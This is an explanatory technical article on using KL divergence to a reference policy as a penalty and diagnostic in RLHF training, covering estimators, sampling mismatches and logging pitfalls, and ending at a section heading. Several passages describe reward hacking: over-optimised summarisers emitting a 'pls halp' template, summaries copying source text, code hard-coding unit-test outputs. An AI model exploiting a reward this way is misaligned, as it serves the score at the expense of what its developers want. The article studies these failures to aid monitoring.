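# KL divergence to the reference policy as a diagnostic in RLHF-style training

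## Training against a reward, and the distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model toward responses that people prefer. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, have it answer many prompts, score the answers, and change the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score only approximates what the developers want, and training against it for long enough tends to expose where the approximation fails. Developers therefore also track how far the model has moved from the one they started with, usually by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

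The comparison makes sense because a language model is a probability distribution. The model works on tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a prompt and the text it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes a response by drawing tokens one at a time until it draws an end marker. In reinforcement learning, a policy is anything that assigns probabilities to actions. The model in training is "the policy", and "the reference policy" is the frozen model from which developers measure its movement, usually a copy of its starting point.

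### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained only to continue internet text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. About 40 contractors helped to write example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate answers to about 13,000 prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model was both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference policy.

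Next the contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. From the rankings the team built a reward model, which is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training fits the difference between two scores to the odds that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

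Only the differences between scores are meaningful here, because adding ten to every score would fit the rankings equally well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The reinforcement learning is a loop. The program draws a batch of prompts, the policy writes a response to each, and the reward model scores every finished response. Another network, the value function, predicts these scores. An update rule then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored better than predicted and lowers it for those that scored worse. The updated policy writes the next batch of responses. Because the policy produces its own training data, a pattern that gets slightly more reward early on appears more often in the next batch, where the update reinforces it again.

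Developers do not need a reward model when a program can test the answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest type of training in this family. An automatic check, such as a unit test for code or answer matching for mathematics problems, supplies the reward, and the rest of the training loop stays the same.

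### Why the reward is only a proxy

The true reward is what the developers want, and the proxy reward is the score that training maximises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Training increases U, but we can't tell from U alone whether the increase came from V or X.

Some of the error is ordinary statistical error. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on a small amount of comparison data from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Labelers also disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons they hadn't been trained on about 70% of the time.

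A reward model can also learn labelers' preferences accurately when those preferences favour the wrong behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, which worried the researchers. The models turned out to be copying whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and the researchers suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate.

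Automatic checkers also have gaps. Any program that returns the right outputs for a unit test's cases will pass, even if those outputs are hard-coded.

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward. Stiennon and colleagues give an example from summarisation. To find out how far they could optimise against their reward model, they trained a range of policies against an early version of it, some much harder than anyone would for a product. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. An over-optimised policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", continues with a triple question mark and some remarks about negative effects, and ends with an obscene wish to change "this" policy, "pls". The policy wrote nearly the same text, including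 the misspelled "postponees", for a user whose landlord would not fix the fridge and for an employee with a complaint about a colleague. Several of the summaries end with "pls halp", though each still conveys the rough gist of its post. The policy had learned a template that the reward model scored highly, and by that stage of optimisation the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

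The reward model was trained on comparisons between summaries written by people and by fairly ordinary models, which didn't include text like this. Ziegler and colleagues describe the general problem as distributional shift, in which a reward model trained on samples from the starting model becomes unreliable when it scores samples from a very different one. The main argument for measuring distance is that the scores are based on data near the starting model but become extrapolations farther from it. This argument concerns average reliability, however, and the copying summaries show that a reward can be wrong about text that looks entirely normal.

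### KL divergence, token by token

Write $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a complete response. The KL divergence from policy to reference on that prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

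For a given prompt, the KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the responses the policy writes. Averaging again over prompts gives a single figure for a training run. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The exact value is a sum over every response the model could write, which is far too many to list, so in practice developers estimate it from sampled responses.

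This whole-response divergence breaks up neatly into pieces, one for each token position. The policy writes left to right, so the probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. The reference assigns its probability to the same text in the same way. The logarithm turns the two products into sums, and the log-ratio of the response becomes the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

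$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

where $p_t$ and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

Now average over responses from the policy. The term for position $t$ depends on nothing that comes later, so the averaging can go in two stages, over the beginnings that the policy writes and then over the next token given each beginning. The average over the next token is a KL divergence in its own right, between two distributions over the vocabulary. That gives the chain rule:

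$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

When responses vary in length, $T$ is the maximum length allowed. The end marker counts as a token, and positions after it add nothing to the KL divergence.

The sum starts at the first token of the response. It excludes prompt tokens because they come from a dataset and neither model generated them. In the ratio of the joint probabilities of prompt and response, the prompt's probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Including the prompt's log-ratios by mistake adds a comparison of how well the two models predict the prompt, which is a different quantity and can even be negative on average.

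A response of two tokens is enough to see all this at work. Suppose the first token is either A or B. The policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence at this position is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats.

After A, the second token is C or D. The policy gives these 0.9 and 0.1, the reference 0.6 and 0.4, and the same sum comes to 0.226 nats. After B the two models agree, so the divergence there is zero. The policy writes A 80% of the time, and the whole-response divergence is therefore 0.193 + 0.8 × 0.226 = 0.374 nats. Going back to the definition and working with complete responses gives the same answer:

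| Response | Probability under policy | Probability under reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | 0.72 | 0.30 | +0.875 |
| A then D | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.916 |
| B then either | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.916 |

The weighted average is 0.72 × 0.875 − 0.28 × 0.916, or 0.374 again. (The last row lumps together two responses with the same ratio.)

The weight of 0.8 on the disagreement after A is the policy's probability of writing A. If the policy wrote A one time in a hundred, the same disagreement would add only 0.002 nats. Kwa and colleagues' definition includes this weighting because it compares the two models' choices at the states the policy reaches. Even large differences between the models therefore add little to the divergence if they occur in states the policy rarely reaches.

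### Reading the number

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since ln z is at most z − 1, the average of ln(π_ref/π) under the policy is at most the average of π_ref/π − 1, which cannot exceed zero. The KL divergence is the negative of that first average, so it cannot be below zero. Individual responses can still have negative log-ratios, as 28% of the policy's responses do in the table above.

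The order of the two distributions also matters. Lambert explains that the order used in RLHF, with the policy first, penalises the new model heavily for putting substantial probability where the reference puts little. The other order penalises it for putting too little where the reference puts a lot. Suppose training takes a phrase that the reference would use once in a million responses and raises it to half of all responses. The divergence is about 6.2 nats with the policy first and 0.69 with the reference first. Now suppose instead that the policy completely abandons a kind of answer that the reference gave half the time, and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is then only 0.69 nats with the policy first, but infinite with the reference first. The version that developers watch is therefore more sensitive to strange new behaviour than to the disappearance of old behaviour. People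 in the field still often say "KL distance", as does Lambert, who notes that it fails the formal requirements for a distance.

The KL divergence to the reference policy has no upper limit. If a policy always gives the same response, its divergence equals minus the log-probability of that response under the reference, which can be very large for a strange response. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. They calculated that a policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise matched Llama 2, would have a divergence of 13.35 nats.

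The divergence also depends on response length. Every position adds a term that is zero or more, so a steady difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a hundred tokens and 50 over a thousand. A total is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the responses were. Ziegler and colleagues held two of their policies at 6 and 10 nats for continuations of 24 tokens, or 0.25 and about 0.4 nats per token. Stiennon and colleagues reported a divergence of 250 for the policy behind the "pls halp" summaries. If its summaries stayed within the task's limit of 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the per-token divergence, which allows a fairer comparison between short and long responses. However, a few very unusual tokens in a long answer barely change this average, so it can hide them.

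Perhaps the most useful way to interpret the KL divergence is as evidence about which model wrote a response. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a response came from the policy or the reference. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading it are the ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to it, and the log-ratio is the logarithm of those odds. The KL divergence is therefore the expected weight of evidence for the policy when the policy wrote the response. Averaged on the logarithmic scale, the odds are roughly 1.5 to 1 for the two-token example, about 400 to 1 at 6 nats, and about 22,000 to 1 at 10 nats. A judge with access to both models' probabilities could thus identify Ziegler and colleagues' 10-nat policy almost every time from two dozen tokens, but would learn only that the model had changed. The policy was trained to write cheerful continuations, so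 a good part of the 10 nats presumably reflects that intended change.

### A different divergence inside PPO

Training code and papers also use a second KL divergence, which is easy to confuse with the divergence to the reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues updated their policy with proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a way to take several rounds of gradient steps on each batch of samples. Those steps become unreliable once the policy has moved far from the version that produced the batch, so PPO limits the movement. The standard form clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, which removes any incentive to push the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. An alternative form penalises the KL divergence between the version that produced the batch and the updated policy.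 It did somewhat worse than clipping in the paper's tests on simulated robots.

Both forms compare the policy with itself one update earlier. After each update the new policy becomes the old one, so small permitted steps can add up to a large change. In the worked example, A and B each have probability 0.5 at the first token before any training. If each update cuts the probability of B by a fifth, which the band allows, then after four updates A is at 0.795 and B at 0.205, very close to the example's 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence for each update is at most about 0.02 nats, and the four sum to about 0.05, but the divergence from the starting point is 0.19.

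The notation adds to the confusion between the two divergences. Both *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) write PPO's penalty as β times a KL divergence, as RLHF papers do, but with the old policy in place of the reference policy. Schulman and colleagues put the old policy first, whereas RLHF papers usually put the current policy first. InstructGPT's training combined PPO with a penalty for divergence from the supervised model. In a run like that, a chart labelled only "KL" could show either divergence, and the step-to-step divergence can stay flat while the policy drifts steadily away from the reference.

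### The penalised objective and where it came from

The standard way of holding the policy near the reference is to subtract the divergence from the reward. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts and the penalty coefficient β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs. At that price, a response that the policy has made ten times as probable as before loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, from its score. It has to be better by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation to be worth it. In typical implementations, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)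 sets out, the reward arrives in one lump at the end of the response while the penalty falls on each token separately. The chain rule is what makes that bookkeeping legitimate.

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues a reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to networks that generate sequences. The researchers had a network that composed melodies by predicting the next note, but the melodies lacked direction. Rules from music theory could supply a reward, but the researchers did not trust hand-written rules to capture what makes a melody good. So they kept a fixed copy of the original network and trained a second one to satisfy the rules, with a penalty for its KL divergence from the copy. Ψ-learning, one of the earlier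 methods they built on, had measured divergence from the policy at the previous iteration, much as PPO does. Keeping the copy fixed preserved what the network had learned from real music.

They also tried a simpler reward that included only the log-probability under the original network. A policy that maximises this reward always picks the single best next note. The full KL divergence also includes the policy's own log-probability, which acts as an entropy bonus (a reward for variety), so the best policy keeps some randomness.

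Ziegler and colleagues credited this work and a 2019 paper on dialogue by Jaques and others when they applied the penalty to GPT-2 with a reward model trained on human choices. They used the penalty as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. In their story-continuation tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy they trained to produce positive sentiment wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

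A year later Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to larger models and measured the divergence from a model already trained to summarise by supervised learning. They varied β and had people judge the summaries, finding that light optimisation improved them but heavy optimisation made them much worse. InstructGPT then extended the penalty from single tasks to open-ended requests from paying customers and other users of OpenAI's interface. Ouyang and colleagues applied it at each token to mitigate what they called overoptimization of the reward model. Performance on several public language benchmarks still fell, and they recovered most of it by mixing in further training on the internet text used in pretraining. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty to a reference policy.

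### Restraint and gauge

KL divergence to the reference policy has been used both as a penalty and as a diagnostic. The penalty is part of the training objective and changes what the policy learns, while the diagnostic affects training only if someone acts on it. Developers can use either without the other. If they remove the penalty by setting β to zero, they can still run the reference model over the sampled responses and record the log-ratios, though this requires keeping a second model in memory.

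The KL penalty coefficient β does not by itself determine how far the policy ends up from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β automatically to hold the divergence at a chosen value. This solved the comparison problem but made the divergence less informative as a diagnostic. When a controller holds the divergence at 10 nats, a measurement of 10 nats shows little except that the controller works. Any growing pressure on the policy to move away from the reference would instead appear as a rise in β.

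Researchers have also used KL divergence to study forgetting. Lambert reports a 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, tracked how much the model had forgotten of its old tasks (R² = 0.96). Their divergence puts the original model first, so it rises sharply when the fine-tuned model loses old behaviour. The divergence on an RLHF chart puts the fine-tuned model first, so the result does not automatically carry over to it.

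The KL penalty can also work as designed while training goes badly wrong. During one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That would ordinarily have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest human ratings while the penalty still kept its output in natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced only fluent text of that kind, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

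## Estimating the divergence from sampled responses

The KL divergence is defined as a sum over every response the policy could write. Ziegler and colleagues' story continuations were only 24 tokens long, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹¹³ responses of that length. The chain rule doesn't remove the difficulty. It reduces the sum at each position to one over the vocabulary, which a computer can do exactly, but it then averages that sum over all the beginnings the policy might have written, and there are far too many of those. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that efficient exact methods exist for some very simple models of text, but that we shouldn't expect one for neural language models.

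### From a batch of responses to one number

To make an estimate, a program samples one or more responses from the policy for each prompt in a set and saves the tokens as well as the text. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that retokenizing the text can give a different sequence, so the program would score tokens that the policy never chose.

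The policy and the reference then each process the prompt followed by the response. Because the text already exists, each model can compute every token's probability in one pass. For each token, the program subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's.

The total excludes the differences at prompt and padding positions. Padding is the filler added after short responses to make every row in a batch the same length. A mask of ones and zeros marks which positions to include, with a one for the end marker and zeros for everything after it. Mistakes in the mask produce no error message. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a bug in verl, an open-source training library. When a response never reached an end marker, the mask counted the padding after it as response tokens, up to the maximum length, which distorted the KL divergence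 and several other statistics. Runs on long coding tasks were especially vulnerable because many attempts never finish.

Adding the per-token log-probability differences between the policy and the reference over a response gives an estimate of the whole-response divergence, which the program averages over the responses to each prompt and then over prompts. A per-token figure depends heavily on whether the program divides by length before or after averaging. Suppose a batch has two responses, one with 5 nats over 10 tokens and one with 9.9 nats over 990 tokens. The average total is 7.45 nats. Dividing all the nats by all the tokens gives 0.015 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' per-token figures gives 0.255. A chart labeled "mean KL" could show either per-token figure, even though the second is about 17 times the first.

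### k1, k2 and k3

The log-ratio is only one of the quantities that a program can average. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared it with two alternatives, and his labels for them have become standard. Write r for the reference probability of a sampled token divided by its policy probability, so that a token which training has made more likely has r below 1. Then

$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

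The first token of the earlier worked example shows how they behave. The policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the reference gives each 0.5, and the exact divergence is 0.193 nats.

| Sampled token | Policy probability | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average under the policy | | 1 | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |

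k1 has the right average, because its average is the definition of the KL divergence, but single values swing widely and can be negative. Its standard deviation here is 0.55, nearly three times the quantity it estimates. k2 is never negative and varies much less. However, it averages 0.172, so it is biased, and no number of samples will correct that.

k3 keeps the correct average by adding something to k1 that averages zero. The average of r under the policy is the sum of π × (π_ref/π) over all tokens, which is the sum of the reference's probabilities, or 1. So r − 1 averages zero. It is also large and positive for exactly those tokens where k1 is negative, and much of the noise cancels. The standard deviation falls to 0.20, and k1 would need about eight times as many samples to be as precise. k3 can't be negative either, since ln r is never more than r − 1.

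Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard deviation of the averaged estimate to 10% of the true value would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. k2's bias was only 0.2%, because its average and the KL divergence agree to leading order when the two distributions are very close. At a true divergence of 0.5, k2's bias was 25% upward, whereas in the table it is 11% downward. Because the bias varies in both size and direction, a developer can't fix k2 with a standard correction factor.

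Charts of k1 often show negative values early in a run. Occasional negative values are ordinary sampling noise when the policy has barely moved. With a true divergence of 0.005 and 100 samples, the average of k1 falls below zero about 31% of the time.

For language models, a program can apply the formulas to each token and add up the results, or apply them once to the probabilities of the complete response. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that k1 and k3 both remain unbiased estimates of the whole-response divergence when summed over tokens. However, k3 gives a biased gradient when used as a penalty in the training loss. For a given response, the two methods produce the same k1 value, because logarithms add, but different k3 values that agree on average over many responses.

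### Where k3 fails

Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2, and in his tests it was also less noisy than k1. Those tests used normal distributions that overlapped heavily, so the results may not hold when a trained policy becomes nearly certain where the reference was undecided.

Suppose the policy now gives A a probability of 0.9999 and B 0.0001, while the reference still gives each 0.5. The exact divergence is 0.692 nats. When the policy draws A, k1 is 0.693, which is almost exact, but k3 is only 0.193. The rest of k3's average comes from B, for which r is 5,000 and k3 is about 4,990. In a sample of 1,000 such tokens, there is a 90% chance that B never appears. The k3 average is then 28% of the true value, with no visible noise. If B appears once, the average jumps to about 5.2. k3 is still unbiased, but its average over a sample of realistic size won't be close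 to the true value.

Amini and colleagues found the same problem in a real model. Their reference was GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. They trained the policy to write positive reviews with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They then drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 short prompts and computed each estimator on subsets of the responses. k1 gave 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when it used one response per prompt. k3, applied to whole-response probabilities, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 was less reliable because negative reviews were common under the reference but very rare under the policy, so the few that were sampled had enormous ratios.

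A whole-response ratio is the product of many token ratios, so it reaches extreme values much more easily than a single-token ratio. The result therefore overstates the weakness of k3 as it is usually computed, token by token. But k3 also shows this weakness in the example with A and B, which involves only a single token.

### Summing over the vocabulary

Amini and colleagues' own proposal uses information that the other estimators discard. A model's pass over a response gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and k1 uses only the one for the token that the policy happened to draw. Their estimator computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and adds these up along the response:

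$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{RB}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary. The name "Rao–Blackwellized" comes from a classical result in statistics that replacing a random quantity with its average, given part of the outcome, cannot increase its variance. The only remaining randomness is in the prefixes $y_{<t}$ sampled from the policy. The estimate is unbiased, and it can't be negative because every term is a KL divergence.

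In the two-token example, a response that starts with A now contributes 0.193 + 0.226 = 0.419 nats, and one that starts with B contributes 0.193. The average is 0.374, as it should be, and the standard deviation is 0.09, compared with 0.80 for k1.

The gain is smaller on real responses because much of their variation comes from the earlier tokens rather than the last token drawn. In the film-review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response per prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. Doubling the number of responses would give roughly the same reduction. The extra arithmetic is small compared with the computation needed to run the models. The main drawback is that the program needs both models' full distributions at each position. Schulman gave the convenience of storing a single log-probability per token as one reason for using sampled estimators.

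Amini and colleagues also trained 18 models using the Rao–Blackwellized estimator for the penalty and 18 using the plain estimator, at penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, 76% came from the Rao–Blackwellized group.

### When another distribution wrote the tokens

Each of these estimators assumes that the policy being scored also drew the tokens. Often a slightly different distribution drew them. Call it q. The average of k1 over its responses is then

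$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The k1 average estimates the sampler's divergence from the reference minus its divergence from the policy. This difference is negative whenever the sampler is closer to the reference than to the policy, so a k1 average that stays below zero over many large batches points to a fault in the sampling or scoring.

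Stale weights can cause this. In many systems, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the policy, and the copy used for generation lags behind. In the extreme case, that copy never updates and still draws A and B half the time each. k1 then averages −0.223 and k3 averages 0.339, when the true figure is 0.193. The k1 average is recognizably wrong because KL divergence can't be negative, but the k3 average looks reasonable. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* includes a warning that on tokens from any source other than the current policy, the result is still nonnegative but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

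Amini and colleagues correct for samples drawn from an older policy by multiplying each response's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This gives the right average, but Shah and colleagues warn that these ratios vary greatly for long responses. If the current policy makes every token just 1% more probable, a response of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 21,000. It is usually better to measure the divergence on a few hundred fresh responses.

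Sampling settings have a similar effect. A temperature below 1 sharpens a model's next-token distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. At a temperature of 0.5, the policy in the example draws A about 94% of the time. If the program scores those tokens as though the temperature were 1, k1 averages 0.388 and k3 averages 0.124. Neither matches the divergence of the scored policy, 0.193, or of the sharpened one, 0.469. Top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens and draws only from the rest, distorts the figures in the same way. Li and colleagues' remedy is to have the sampler report the probabilities it actually drew from. Verma also reports that the inference engine vLLM silently set the temperature to zero when asked for a single response, which shows up as repeated requests with the same prompt returning the same text.

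Computing k1 and k3 on the same batch is a quick way to check for these problems. The difference k3 − k1 equals r − 1, which should average zero, so r should average 1. In the temperature example it averages 0.735. An average below 1 isn't conclusive, because missing rare tokens with huge ratios can also lower it, but it is a good reason to look at how the program drew the tokens.

### Two engines, one set of weights

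The sampler and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights and settings are identical. Large training systems write responses with an inference engine built for speed and compute updates with separate software, and the two round their arithmetic differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two systems on one sentence from the model Qwen3-8B. The log-probabilities of the same tokens differ, and at some positions the most likely token differs too. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process the token.

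Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured the gap as a KL divergence from engine to trainer. For an unmodified vLLM engine in 16-bit precision, it was 0.0008 nats per token. Over a thousand tokens that adds up to 0.8 nats, which could be a substantial part of the estimated divergence from the reference early in a run. The gap affects the estimate most directly when a program takes the policy's log-probabilities from the engine and the reference's from the trainer. Scoring both with the trainer's code avoids this. It also allows a check at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are the same model and every log-ratio should be zero.

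Engines that store numbers in 8 or 4 bits to save memory have larger gaps. Verma measured a divergence of 7.61 per response with an 8-bit cache and 6.86 with 4-bit weights, and rejected both for reinforcement learning. In a related kind of training, where a fixed teacher model scores each token, Yu and colleagues got good results from 8-bit engines as long as certain layers stayed in 16 bits. That training tolerated more than 200 times the standard engine's mismatch on their 7-billion-parameter model, while two reinforcement learning methods broke down at about 12 and 60 times. Measuring the gap is therefore a better way to judge whether an engine is safe than looking at the number of bits.

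Rounding errors and stale weights contribute differently to the divergence between sampler and trainer over time. Li and colleagues separated the two by scoring each token a third time, with the trainer's software but the sampler's older weights. The numerical part stayed roughly constant during training, whereas the part due to stale weights grew with each update. On a chart of the divergence between sampler and trainer, a flat offset therefore suggests rounding, and a climb that resets whenever the sampler receives new weights suggests staleness. Li and colleagues also found that training on stale samples could collapse without this showing in the KL divergence measured on the sampler's text. Those samples come from an older policy, and the new policy may have gone wrong mainly in contexts that they no longer cover.

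### Correct averages that still mislead

A batch drawn from the right distribution can still give a poor estimate of the divergence. Kwa and colleagues describe a hypothetical policy that writes one bizarre high-scoring sequence 1% of the time and has a divergence of 13.35 nats. A batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of missing that sequence, and the estimate is then close to zero. If the sequence appears once, it adds about 21 nats to the batch average. Summing over the vocabulary at each token helps little, because the divergence later in the sequence shows up only in responses that have already started it. The problem appears as an isolated spike in an otherwise flat chart, which smoothing would hide. Recording the largest values as well as the mean helps, and the training toolkit twinkle-kit has a metric for the highest KL at any single token.

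Per-token averages can fall even as the policy moves further from the reference. Suppose that early in training the policy diverges by 0.02 nats per token over responses of 200 tokens, and later by 0.01 over responses of 1,000. The per-token average halves, but the whole-response divergence rises from 4 nats to 10, and the total limits how far training can shift the policy toward an exploit. Plotting response length next to the divergence makes this easy to spot.

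Very small KL estimates are also sensitive to numerical precision. Verma found that computing a near-zero KL divergence in 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic changed whether a configuration passed a test.

### What training libraries log

Training libraries use "KL" for several different comparisons. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a method that rates each response against others to the same prompt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines the GRPO metric `kl` as the average divergence between the model and the reference model on the model's responses, which is the quantity needed for this kind of monitoring. Swift, another training framework, defines `kl` the same way but logs it only if the penalty coefficient is nonzero, so turning off the penalty also removes the metric from the logs.

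Other KL metrics compare different pairs of distributions. `approx_kl` in RLinf's *Training Metrics* compares the old and new policies, like the divergence inside PPO. In verl, `rollout_corr/kl` compares the sampler with the trainer. According to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), verl logs this metric at every step, while computing the reference model's log-probabilities is optional. Since verl's *Config Explanation* lists the KL loss as off by default, the only "KL" on a verl dashboard may not measure divergence from the reference policy.

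The choice of estimator varies too. Shah and colleagues report that early RLHF work used k1, and that GRPO made k3 popular. verl's optional KL loss defaults to `low_var_kl`, which nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* identifies as k3. The other options listed there are k1, its absolute value, k2 and `full`. The absolute value of k1 does not estimate the KL divergence; in the example it averages 0.559, almost three times the true figure. Averaging conventions also differ between libraries, and Verma warns that the same training recipe can give different numbers in TRL and verl for this reason alone.

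### Settings to record

Two runs are comparable only if their divergences measure the same thing, so a developer should save the following with each chart:

- the exact reference checkpoint, and which distribution comes first in the divergence
- the estimator, and whether the program applied it to tokens or to whole responses
- the averaging rule, the mask, and the distribution of response lengths
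- the prompts, the number of responses to each, and the random seeds
- the temperature, any top-p cutoff, and the maximum response length, for sampling and for scoring
- the inference engine, its numerical precision, and how many updates its weights lagged behind
- the library versions, the tokenizer, and the template that formats the prompts

Verma recommends storing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the tokenizer and the template, because a small change in either can be hard to notice. Storing the sampled tokens with their log-probabilities under both models is also useful, and adds only two numbers per token. If one team charted k1 totals and another charted k3 per token, either can use these records to recompute its figures to match the other's. Differences in how the runs sampled are harder to correct. The safest comparison then is to load both final policies, draw new responses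 to the same prompts under the same settings, and score them with one program.

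## Choosing the reference policy and the penalty
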